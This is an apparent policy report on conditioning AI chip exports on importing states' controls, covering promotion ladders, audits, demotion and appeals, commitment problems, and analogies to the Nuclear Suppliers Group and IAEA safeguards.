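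American standards are also unfinished. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from running equipment. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson published a first draft of federal guidance in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. At a workshop that month, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, heard about a RAND standard for SL3. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) laid the groundwork for physical security advice that the trade group had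 not yet written.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running trained models. These sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so they would be better suited to emergency services or defence than to an ordinary cloud business.

Whether a supplier may demand more abroad than at home depends on the risk. The United States can investigate a theft in Virginia with its own police, and it doesn't need a foreign government's promise that nobody will seize the chips there, but it has good reason to ask other states for such promises. Guarding a site in Abu Dhabi well also prevents thefts there, even if a site in Virginia is poorly guarded.

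For weights, the double standard is much harder to defend. If a company keeps one copy of a model in Abu Dhabi at SL4 and another in Virginia at SL2, a thief can steal the copy in Virginia. The stricter requirement would cost the UAE money and do little to keep the model secret. BIS accepted a similar principle in one part of the 2025 rule. It said it would restrict approved companies' customers from running models remotely only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

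A supplier should therefore require no stricter security for model weights held abroad than it requires of companies at home. It could show this by inviting the host state's experts to join a test of a comparable American site. If testers got into that site, the supplier would have to give its own companies the same repair deadline it gives foreign ones.

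## How should the conditions be combined, who should judge them, and how is promotion withdrawn?

Suppose a state scores 95 out of 100 for its enforcement of export controls, 90 for its diversion record, 90 for the security of its data centers and 35 for its cloud providers' customer checks. Its average is

(95 + 90 + 90 + 35) ÷ 4 = 77.5

A state that averages at least 75 across the conditions but scores below 60 on at least one of them is promoted if the supplier requires only that average, but not if the supplier requires at least 60 on every condition.

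### Why floors suit diversion

Prohibited buyers can choose which weakness to exploit, so an average of a state's scores can understate the risk. If each score were the percentage of attempts that the state would stop at that point, a buyer who chose at random would succeed 22.5 percent of the time, as the average implies. A buyer who had noticed the poor customer checks would rent chips from a careless provider and succeed 65 percent of the time.

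An average can also encourage the wrong reforms. If this state raised its enforcement and security scores to 100, its average would rise by almost four points, but the same buyer would still rent the same chips. The Peddling Peril Index has this weakness because it adds up points. A country that earned nothing for its legislation could in principle still get 1,100 of the 1,300 points, nearly twice the average score.

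The case for floors is imperfect because the conditions overlap. Good police may catch a customer who has deceived a cloud provider, so a state with excellent enforcement and a 59 for customer checks could be safer than one that scores 60 on everything.

Each added floor also makes it more likely that measurement error will exclude a suitable state. Suppose a suitable state has a 95 percent chance of passing each test that it ought to pass. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing four tests is 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. If the supplier made each of the seven customer-check conditions a separate floor, 30 percent of suitable states would fail at least one of those seven. A supplier should therefore set only a few floors and quickly retest any state that narrowly misses one.

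Points are useful for comparing states that have cleared every floor. If three of them each ask for 50,000 chips and the supplier will release only 100,000, it can rank them by score. A state below a floor can also see from its points that its reforms are working, for example if its score for customer checks rises from 35 to 50.

### A promotion ladder

A state that meets the floors with 2,000 chips has not shown that it can look after 200,000. The supplier could raise the cap in steps and require new evidence at each step. The figures in this table are examples, and the caps are in H100-equivalents.

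| Step | Cap | Time at the step below | Loss rate that audits must exclude | Chips to check, finding all | Loss still possible at the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | None | None | None | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 year | 5 percent | 59 | 500 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 2 years | 1 percent | About 300 | 500 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 2 years | 0.25 percent | About 1,200 | 500 |

To reach step 1, a state needs a law against unlicensed reexport, a chip register and an agreement to admit inspectors. The state has no record yet, so the supplier should set the cap low enough that it could accept losing every chip. From step 2, the state must also meet the minimum for every condition. The audits become stricter as the cap grows, which keeps the possible loss at about 500 chips.

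This calculation assumes that a state will lose the same share of 50,000 chips as it lost of 10,000. It might lose a larger share, because the extra chips could overwhelm its inspectors or a larger market could attract more capable smugglers. Each promotion should therefore be provisional for a year. A state moving from 10,000 chips to 50,000 would get the extra 40,000 in four quarterly batches, and inspectors would check a sample of each batch before the supplier released the next. The supplier could hold back a batch without formally demoting the state.

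A state would take five years to reach the top step, and by then a cap fixed today might provide little computing power compared with what leading AI companies have. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, calculated that the 2025 cap of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The supplier should therefore review the caps every year, although it may have security reasons not to raise them in line with the industry.

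The judge also needs a deadline, such as 120 days from receiving a complete application, with one opportunity to ask for missing evidence. If the judge misses the deadline without giving reasons, a state that has passed its audits should get the first quarterly batch of the next step. The judge could then still refuse promotion, but it couldn't block a state by doing nothing.

### Publish the test but not the sample

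If a supplier publishes its indicators, governments may raise their scores without improving their controls. A state that earns points for customs staff could hire clerks who never inspect a container. But if the supplier keeps the indicators secret, honest governments can't prepare, and nobody can tell whether the judge treated two similar states alike.

The 2025 rule shows the problem with keeping criteria secret. CSIS tried to work out why Poland and the Baltic states were missing from the top tier and inferred that the United States was unofficially selecting partners whose reexport controls and enforcement mirrored its own. This may be right, but the Polish government could hardly have planned a reform based on a think tank's inference.

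The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had a related problem with checklists. From the late 1980s it followed criteria that set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. In a document for its governing board, the IAEA (2014) acknowledged that it had come to focus more on completing the listed activities than on achieving their purpose.

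Its remedy was to start from the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. Analysts break each plausible path into steps, and the agency sets an objective of detecting each step. The analysts consider what is technically possible without judging what the government intends.

A chip supplier could do the same. On one path, a shell company buys servers from a reseller, says it has installed them in Johor, and ships them to Hong Kong under a false customs declaration. The supplier would test whether the host state could discover the company's real owner, the empty racks and the false customs declaration. Hiring more clerks wouldn't help unless they could detect at least one of these.

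The supplier can publish the conditions, the floors and the sampling method, as long as it keeps the sample and the dates of its visits secret. A state can then prepare for a visit only by keeping all its sites in order, which is what the supplier wants. The IAEA uses short-notice and unannounced inspections in this way, and by the end of 2013 it had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states.

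### Who should judge?

A supplier that judges alone can act quickly, and it has the sales records, the intelligence and the power to grant licences. But it may also want investment, military cooperation or orders for its chip companies, and the UAE's promotion shows how easily these interests can become mixed with a judgement about diversion. A candidate that thinks the supplier got the facts wrong also has nobody else to appeal to.

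The alternatives are a group of suppliers or an independent inspectorate. Both exist for nuclear technology.

#### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear exports. Some of the most sensitive exports are enrichment plants, which can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and reprocessing plants, which can recover plutonium from used fuel. For decades the group asked its members only to use restraint when selling such plants. In June 2011 its 46 members agreed on criteria that, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011), would limit transfers to nations that complied with their nonproliferation obligations and met agreed standards.

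The group's text appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). Members should not approve a transfer unless the recipient:

- belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it
- has no serious, unresolved breach of its inspection agreement with the IAEA
- follows the group's export guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that its export controls are effective
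- has given the supplier assurances about peaceful use, permanent inspection and resale
- has promised to protect the plant to an agreed standard
- has committed itself to international safety standards

A recipient has to meet "at least, all" of these criteria, so perfect compliance with five can't make up for failing the sixth. Some are easier to verify than others. Anyone can look up who belongs to the treaty, and the IAEA, not the candidate, makes the finding about breaches. But a state can meet the export control criterion by reporting that its own controls are effective, and the last three criteria depend on promises. A chip supplier could ask for better evidence, since inspectors can count chips.

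A state that meets the criteria becomes "eligible", but no supplier has to sell to it. Suppliers may still weigh other relevant factors at their national discretion. They should seek a binding promise that the recipient will not enrich uranium above 20 percent, and supply the equipment on terms that prevent the recipient from copying it. Promotion in a chip regime could come with similar limits on use.

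The Nuclear Suppliers Group negotiated for almost a decade before agreeing on collective judgement, according to Viski (2012) in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*. Hibbs (2011) calls the result a patchwork compromise between states most worried about the spread of nuclear technology and others that also feared discrimination by the few countries that dominate the business. Chip suppliers would have similar disagreements, though fewer governments would need to agree.

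#### The exception for India

Politics can still influence the decision when a group is the judge. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had generally agreed to supply a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it put all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, and kept its military programme closed to inspectors. In September 2008, after the United States lobbied hard for a deal, the group exempted India by name from that requirement.

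In return, India committed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters of the exception could reasonably argue that this brought more Indian reactors under inspection than a refusal would have.

But the group didn't turn those commitments into criteria that another state could meet. Israel and Pakistan were also outside the treaty, and neither got an exemption. The IAEA reported that in 2024 all three states still had agreements covering only specified items, so it could draw no conclusion about the rest of their nuclear programmes.

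Any member could have blocked the exception, but none did. A group of chip suppliers would face the same pressure if a powerful member wanted to reward a friendly state. The group would probably have to allow some exceptions, but it could require written reasons and an expiry date for each one, and record exceptions separately from promotions. Other governments would then know that the favoured state had not passed the test. The nuclear group partly maintained this separation in 2011, when it made treaty membership a criterion for receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology, which left India ineligible.

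#### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA does not sell reactors, so it has less reason than a supplier to be lenient or harsh. A state can get lighter routine inspection if the IAEA reaches the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use.

The state first has to bring into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under inspection, and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency then looks for signs that declared material has gone missing or that the state has undeclared material or activities. If it has carried out sufficient checks and found no such signs, it can draw the conclusion.

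The agency can then inspect some declared facilities less often or less thoroughly, although it still follows up any inconsistencies. This suits nuclear inspection, where the aim is to use a limited number of inspectors well. A chip supplier should be more careful about giving the same reward, because giving a state 40,000 more chips and fewer inspections in the same month increases the possible losses and makes them less likely to be found. Lighter inspection should therefore wait until the provisional year ends.

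The agency also tries to keep its judgement separate from diplomacy. It considers six factors, including the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its own accounting for nuclear material and its cooperation with inspectors, and excludes political considerations. A team of specialists evaluates each state. A division director, a departmental committee and a separate quality section then review the team's report. IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments.

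The process can be slow. In 2024, the agency had drawn the conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements, including Morocco for the first time. A year later the total was still 75, and the agency was evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Some of the 63 may have provided too little information, but a standard of "sufficient" checks sets no deadline for answering them.

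The agency also has to renew the conclusion every year, and states can lose it. Ukraine was among the 53 states under lighter inspection in 2014. For 2025 the agency again could not draw the conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material, though the agency found no sign of a proliferation concern. A chip regime should likewise be able to say, without accusing a state of anything, that it cannot currently vouch for that state.

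#### Dividing the work

In the nuclear system, supplier governments decide whether to sell an enrichment plant, but they rely on the IAEA to determine whether the buyer has broken its inspection agreement. Chip suppliers could likewise leave fact-finding to an inspectorate, which would measure losses and test customer checks, while the suppliers set the minimum standards and decide on promotion. If they refused to promote a state that had passed, they would have to say openly that their reasons were political.

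No such inspectorate exists for chips, and building one on the scale of the IAEA could take many years. A joint team could start sooner, with inspectors from two supplier states and one importing state in another region. A single government would find it harder to change the results, though the team would not be fully independent.

### Demotion

The Bureau of Industry and Security threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but in the summary of its November 2026 rule it did not say which conduct would lead to which penalty. A government can't weigh a penalty it can't predict, so the supplier and the state should agree on responses when the state is promoted. The periods in this table are examples.

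| Finding | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports or errors in the chip register | Written warning | 60 days to correct them |
| A condition below its floor, or losses above the limit | No new chips | 180 days to fix the problem |
| The problem remains after 180 days, or the state refuses to admit inspectors | One step down | One year before the state can reapply |
| Senior officials helped to divert chips | No shipments to anyone in the country | Five years before the state can reapply |
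| Inspectors can't reach the chips for reasons outside the government's control | No new chips, but no finding of fault | Until inspectors can return |

A state that slips from 61 to 59 may just have had an unlucky sample. It should get a retest during the 180 days, and the supplier should lift the freeze as soon as the state passes.

A step down is more serious, but it doesn't remove existing chips, so a state with 50,000 chips that moves to a cap of 10,000 still has 50,000. In practice, it can't import more chips, even to replace broken ones, and must complete a new evidence period before returning to its old step.

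#### Notice, reasons and appeal

Except in an emergency, the supplier should give the state 30 days' notice before a step down and explain which condition the state failed, what the evidence is and how the state could fix the failure. Some evidence may come from spies or from another government. The IAEA also receives such information and, after checking it, has found some accurate and some not credible. When it follows up, it first raises the matter with the state concerned. A chip supplier could do the same by disclosing the substance of an allegation and protecting its source.

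The state should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision. The state and the supplier could each name one member of a panel and choose a third together. All three would have permission to see the secret evidence, and the panel would have 90 days to decide whether the facts supported the demotion. Restrictions should stay in force during the appeal, because the supplier can't recover chips that it ships in the meantime. This is hard on a wrongly demoted state, so the panel should be able to return it to its old step immediately, without a new evidence period.

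#### Emergency suspension

Thirty days' notice would be far too long if officials learned that smugglers were emptying a data center. The supplier should be able to stop shipments the same day and explain afterwards. To keep suppliers from using this to avoid the normal procedure, the suspension should end after 60 days unless the supplier has sent a full notice with its evidence. The supplier shouldn't be able to suspend the state again on the same facts.

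The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar arrangement. Under its guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers that suspect a violation should consult promptly and consider suspending transfers in the meantime. The whole group meets within a month to compare policies and agree on a response if the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, or that the IAEA can't verify that no material has been diverted. The second trigger isn't limited to cases where the state has obstructed inspectors, so the group might also have to meet over a country like Ukraine, where the obstacle was outside the government's control.

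### What can a supplier take back?

A supplier can stop new shipments in a day. It can also refuse spare parts, end software updates and technical support, cancel licences, and stop the state's companies from renting chips in the supplier's data centers. Cutting off rented chips takes effect at once, while refusing spare parts might matter only after several months.

Installed chips will keep working. If 5 percent failed each year and nobody could replace them, a state with 50,000 would still have about 43,000 after three years. Its engineers could keep using old software. The supplier also can't take back models the state's companies have already trained, or the skills people gained by training them.

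Under the nuclear guidelines, a recipient should let the supplier reclaim its goods if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the recipient rejects other ways of verifying them. A chip agreement could contain the same rule. It would help with a government that respected the agreement but could no longer protect the chips, though one that had knowingly passed chips to a restricted country would probably ignore it.

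Demotion therefore works mainly through the chips a state still hopes to receive. A state with 10,000 chips that expects another 40,000 has a lot to lose. A state at the top step may have less to lose, although it will eventually want to replace its obsolete chips.

### Can the supplier keep its promise?

A five-year climb spans at least one US presidential election, and US policy has changed too often since January 2025 for a government to assume that the promotion scheme will last that long. This uncertainty could deter reform. Suppose the necessary reforms cost a state $100 million and reaching the top would be worth $300 million. If the state cared only about that final reward, it should reform only if the chance of getting it was above one in three. If the climb spanned two changes of president, and each new president had an even chance of keeping the scheme, the chance would be one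 in four, too low to justify the reforms.

Smaller, earlier rewards make the promise easier to believe. Under the example ladder, a state could earn its first promotion after a year, whatever happened later. The supplier could also pay for the chip register and train the inspectors, so the state would lose less if the policy changed.

Congress could write the ladder into law, which would be harder to reverse than a BIS regulation. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and a president would probably keep some power to block exports on security grounds. A supplier group could offer more stability. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can change its guidelines only by unanimous consent, so a newly elected government in one country can't change them alone. Its members can still refuse any particular sale, however, so stable criteria don't guarantee supply.

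A supplier can't sensibly guarantee supply, since it has to be able to stop shipments if chips disappear. It could instead promise to keep a state's earned cap for two years after a change of policy, and to honour orders it has already approved, unless the state breaks a condition. A new president could break this promise too, but would have to do so openly and against a state with a documented record of compliance.

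CSIS argues that the benefits of such a system must always seem within reach, even to countries that will never obtain them, or the system will breed resentment. But the appearance of a chance won't prevent resentment for long, because a government that hired the inspectors, opened its data centers and passed every audit would have more reason to resent a refusal than one that had never been offered promotion.

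## What if more compute makes a trusted state a greater risk?

Promotion gives a state more compute for good conduct, which makes any later misconduct more harmful. A state at the top of the example ladder has passed five years of audits and may hold 200,000 chips. The audits show that smugglers have probably taken no more than about 500 of them, but not how a future government might use the rest. That government could use them for large cyberattacks, or let a company train a dangerous model without testing it, and do far more damage than it could have done with the state's first 2,000 chips.

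### A simple model of expected harm

A supplier could estimate the risk as

expected harm per year = chance of serious misuse in a year × scale of the harm

Suppose a state has 20,000 chips and the supplier puts the yearly chance of serious misuse at 4 percent. After several good years, the supplier lowers its estimate to 1 percent and raises the cap to 200,000 chips. If harm is proportional to the number of chips, expected harm grows by a factor of 2.5, from 0.04 × 20,000 = 800 to 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000, even though the state is only a quarter as likely to misuse its chips.

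If harm grows with the square root of the number of chips, expected harm falls by about a fifth, from 0.04 × √20,000 ≈ 5.7 to 0.01 × √200,000 ≈ 4.5. The result depends on how quickly harm grows as chips are added.

| How harm grows with the number of chips | Expected harm after the promotion, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.25 |
| With the square root | 0.8 |
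| In proportion | 2.5 |
| With the power 1.5 | 7.9 |
| No harm is possible below 100,000 chips | Rises from zero |

If harm is proportional to the number of chips raised to some power, this promotion increases expected harm whenever that power is above about 0.6. Nobody knows the relationship, and it probably differs between kinds of misuse. A government that already monitors all its citizens' messages may gain little from ten times as many chips. Training a model that can help design a biological weapon might require some minimum amount of compute, so extra chips would add little danger until the state reaches that amount.

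The chance of misuse is also very hard to estimate. Inspectors can check 300 chips in a few weeks, but a state's record of conduct grows by only one year at a time. Five years without serious misuse would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly chance is no more than 45 percent. Showing that it is no more than 1 percent would take about 300 years without serious misuse. A supplier's estimate of 1 percent would therefore rest mostly on its judgement of the state's institutions and alliances. The chance might even rise with the number of chips, because more compute makes misuse more tempting.

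The model leaves out the benefits of compute, such as better medical research, and what the state would do if the supplier refused. A supplier could reasonably accept higher expected harm in return for large benefits. But it shouldn't assume that a state is safe to promote just because it has become more trustworthy. If harm is proportional to the number of chips, the supplier in this example could raise the cap to 80,000 without increasing expected harm.

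### A clean diversion record is not evidence of safe development

A state could account for every chip, check every cloud customer and guard every data center, and still let a local company release a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons. The conditions discussed so far test whether a state can keep compute and models away from people who shouldn't have them, but not whether its own developers are careful.

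For large caps, a supplier would need separate evidence about development. It could ask for a law that makes developers notify a regulator before large training runs, lets independent experts test the models and allows the regulator to stop a release. Auditors could use the chip register to check whether developers are notifying the regulator. If the register lists 20,000 chips in one building and their owner has never contacted the regulator, the law isn't working.

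It is harder to say what safety standards a model should have to meet. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that what these standards should contain for the most advanced models was still an open question. He also warned that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies. This matters in a country like the UAE, where the national security adviser chairs the main AI company and a regulator who answered to him could hardly be independent.

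### Why a state can't bind its stronger self

A government may sincerely promise to use its chips responsibly, but it can't guarantee that it will still want to keep the promise once it is more powerful, or that its successors will. Researchers in international relations call this a commitment problem.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land in one round is less likely to win a war in the next.

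Fearon found that the state losing land doesn't fight at once to avoid getting weaker, as long as small transfers of territory cause only small changes in the chance of winning. The other state demands just little enough each time that giving way is no worse than fighting. But war can break out if a small transfer causes a sudden jump in power, for example because the land includes a strategic mountain pass. Both states would be better off if the one that gained the pass could credibly promise not to exploit it, yet both know it would have good reason to break that promise.

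Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism can explain several kinds of war. Bargaining fails if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together gain by avoiding a fight. He also corrected one of Fearon's results. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in power can cause a war between very patient states, because the cost of the war becomes negligible compared with the future they are fighting over. If war instead destroys a fixed share *d* of everything at stake, the jump in the chance of winning has to be at least

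*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

to ensure a war. If war would destroy 20 percent, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

A chip supplier faces a similar problem, though its usual alternative to a deal is refusing to ship, which is much less drastic than war. The recipient makes its promise while it still depends on the supplier, and decides whether to keep that promise after the chips have arrived. A supplier that expects this may refuse a deal that would have benefited both sides.

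This supports raising caps in small steps, but also suggests that steps of equal size may not be equally safe. Risk may jump when a state first has enough compute to train its own leading models and no longer needs the supplier's.

A supplier that expands access in small steps also has to decide where to stop. In Fearon's model, if each gain in territory adds more power than the last, small concessions can continue until the initially smaller state has almost nothing left. If each gain adds less, the two sides tend toward a rough balance, which a supplier that wants to keep its lead might not accept either. We don't know which case chips resemble, so the ladder needs a deliberately chosen limit.

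### Chips last for years, and models can last indefinitely

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a reason to be less worried about commitment. Unlike territory, chips lose value as better ones come out, and this happens so quickly that a state can't stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier of AI. It has to keep buying, so the supplier keeps some of its influence.

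This influence works best on a state that wants to compete at the frontier. A government that only wants to run cyberattacks might be satisfied with four-year-old chips, which demotion would not take away. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a government comes to power that would misuse the chips. Over five years of use, the chance that this happens at least once is about 10 percent.

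Trained models last even longer than chips, because anyone with a copy can make another. If a responsible government supervises the training of a powerful model in 2028, a government that takes power in 2035 can still use it, even if every chip from 2028 has failed.

A state can make its promise more believable by giving up some of its ability to break it. It could, for example, let a foreign provider keep the chips, or accept chips that can't easily train large models. The supplier would then not have to rely as much on the state's future intentions.

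### Comparing the safeguards

| Approach | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | The most powerful model a state can train | Further good conduct earns nothing |
| Smaller steps | Sudden jumps in power | They don't show where to stop |
| Safeguards linked to capability | Dangerous development in every state, however trusted | They depend on reliable tests and inspections |
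| Renting compute | How long a state can misuse it | A customer can keep the models it has trained |
| Reciprocal limits | The supplier's models as well as the recipient's | The most powerful states have to agree |

A cap on chips limits capability only indirectly. Regulators often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and several have used 10^26 as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The next table shows how long a state would need to reach 10^26 if it used all its chips to train one model.

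| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months |
| 50,000 | 2 months |
| 200,000 | 2 weeks |

CSIS thought that countries in the middle tier of the 2025 rule would probably lack the computing capacity for training runs above 10^26 operations. On these figures, a country that had used its whole cap of 50,000 H100s could have completed such a run in two months, although in practice several companies would have owned the chips and kept them at different sites. If a supplier wants to limit what a state can train, it has to monitor the training or limit how many chips can work together.

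Special hardware could help. Belfield describes chips with limits on how fast they can exchange data, which would make it hard to join them into a large training cluster. A supplier might offer these chips to states that it wouldn't trust with normal ones. It could then still reward a state at its ceiling for good conduct, for example with another 100,000 chips to run finished models for the state's hospitals and businesses. Belfield also describes chips that would begin a very large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Each party would have a veto, so the state would have to rely on the others not to use theirs in unrelated disputes. Both ideas need more research before a supplier could depend on them.

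Safeguards linked to capability should apply at every step of the ladder. A state that has earned trust could have fewer chip audits, but a company there that trains a very powerful model should face the same safety tests and security requirements as a company anywhere else. Duties would then depend on how dangerous the models are, so a state with 20,000 chips that trains a leading model would have heavier duties than one with 200,000 chips that only runs small models.

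A provider can cut off rented chips at once but can't retrieve the models trained on them, so the contract could require the most powerful models to stay on the provider's servers until independent experts have tested them. If the customer could download the model afterwards, this would only delay the problem. For a state that mainly wants to use AI, network access to finished models carries less risk, because the state never holds the weights.

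### Proposals that tie compute to safety

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He proposes that the United States and its allies offer other states a package of three commitments. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to keep dangerous systems from non-members. Members that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips.

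O'Keefe recognised the danger that a recipient could take its chips and leave the agreement. He wanted benefit-sharing to help recipients while remaining "robust to their defection". His examples include subsidised access to finished models, capacity reserved for running them, and cash. A state that left could keep the cash, but it couldn't use the cash to train a model unless somebody sold it the compute.

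Belfield's proposal comes closer to a formal condition on states. An international agency would develop safeguards for advanced AI and check whether states complied. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the best chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. A state that fixed its problems could ask for a new assessment. Suppliers would share an interest in this because none would want an unregulated "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut its own rules.

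*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a related scheme in which an International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify only states that restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions could persuade reluctant governments to join, but they would also make exclusion more costly, so the certifier would need a fair appeals process.

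Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing computing power, access to AI systems, and money. They note that governments could make any of these conditional on safety rules, but that sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities or help powerful states coerce weaker ones. They recommend starting with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI development on its current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits, so withholding compute has a downside even when it improves security.

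All these proposals would let some states have more powerful AI than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict everyone, starting with the United States and China. The institute argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would bar anyone from training another model on that scale.

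The agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore do a small run without being monitored, but a run large enough to be banned would take years.

Reciprocal limits would make the commitment problem less one-sided, since the supplier would accept inspectors too. Scher and colleagues would still give the United States and China most of the power to change the agreement. They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up America's lead and some useful AI, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. A chip supplier can't wait for such a treaty before deciding whether to promote Malaysia, but it could adopt part of the idea by accepting at home every safety test it requires abroad.

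### The case against ceilings

A fixed ceiling on compute access can penalize states that comply. Once a state reaches the ceiling, it has little reason to keep improving because further effort won't get it more compute, but the supplier still needs its help to find smugglers.

Ceilings may also protect the supplier's lead more than its security. CSIS said the 2025 rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, and expected it to push them toward American cloud companies. Owners of half-empty data centers in Malaysia, for example, would have loans to repay and might have to lease their buildings to an American company that could get chips immediately. A security policy that sends so much business to the supplier's own firms will attract suspicion.

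The expected-harm model strengthens this objection. Suppose the supplier has 10 million chips and only a 0.1 percent yearly chance of seriously misusing them. If harm is proportional to chips, its expected harm is 10,000, five times that of the promoted state with 200,000 chips. Other states can fairly ask why the largest risk in the model should have no ceiling, even if the supplier replies, correctly, that giving more chips to others can't reduce its own risk.

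Supporters of ceilings have a strong reply if the possible harm is extreme and near. CSIS, though critical of the rule, accepted that the United States might be willing to alienate other countries if it believed human-level AI was only two or three years away. If a mistake could kill millions of people, holding back a few deserving states would do little harm by comparison. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the next generation of AI will be, which no one can determine from a state's export control record.

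Even then, the argument supports a common limit more strongly than one that binds only importers. CSIS suggested a compromise in which countries that couldn't reach the top tier would join an intermediate tier if they agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. They would get higher caps and faster approvals for their companies, and the United States could revise the caps every year. This would reward good conduct, but it wouldn't test whether a country develops AI safely.

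### Could a refused state buy Chinese chips instead?

In early 2025, the threat to buy AI chips from China instead of the United States was weak. CSIS cited figures of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also cited a projection that by the end of that year China would make 1.8 million Ascend chips, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two had used Ascend chips.

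Those figures are now almost two years old. More recently, ChinaTalk estimated that in November 2026 Chinese companies were still renting about a fifth of their AI computing power abroad. This is some indirect evidence of a shortage, since they would have less reason to rent abroad if they could buy enough good chips at home. But these companies may prefer Nvidia chips for their quality or software even when Chinese ones are available, and Beijing could decide to supply a friendly government despite a shortage at home.

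A refused state also doesn't need chips as good as Nvidia's best. If a Chinese chip did a sixth of the work of an H100, a state with 20,000 H100s could double its computing power by buying 120,000 of the Chinese chips. It would need more buildings and electricity, which a rich Gulf state might afford. The American supplier would probably have no right to inspect the new chips.

CSIS thought some countries might try to avoid depending on either power by designing their own mid-range chips, but cautioned that this would take years and that the open chip designs they might start from were still immature. Open models are a faster route because a state can download a capable one without training anything. A ceiling on training therefore does little to limit the capabilities a state can get this way.

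When a state says it will buy compute from China, the supplier should check whether the state has a real offer with a quantity, a price and delivery dates. If it does, a ceiling set too low could push the state to accept that offer and end up with more total compute under fewer safeguards. Without such an offer, the supplier still has time to negotiate, but it shouldn't assume this will last.

### Fixed thresholds go out of date

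CSIS estimated that the 2025 cap of 50,000 H100s would equal about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027, so a state held to a fixed cap falls behind other countries.

A fixed cap on chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if algorithms keep improving, a growing share of the world's existing hardware will be enough for dangerous uses. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year. After three years, a state could do in about five weeks what would have taken ten months at the start, using the same 10,000 chips. The state and its supplier can therefore both be right when the state says it is falling behind and the supplier says the state's chips have become more dangerous.

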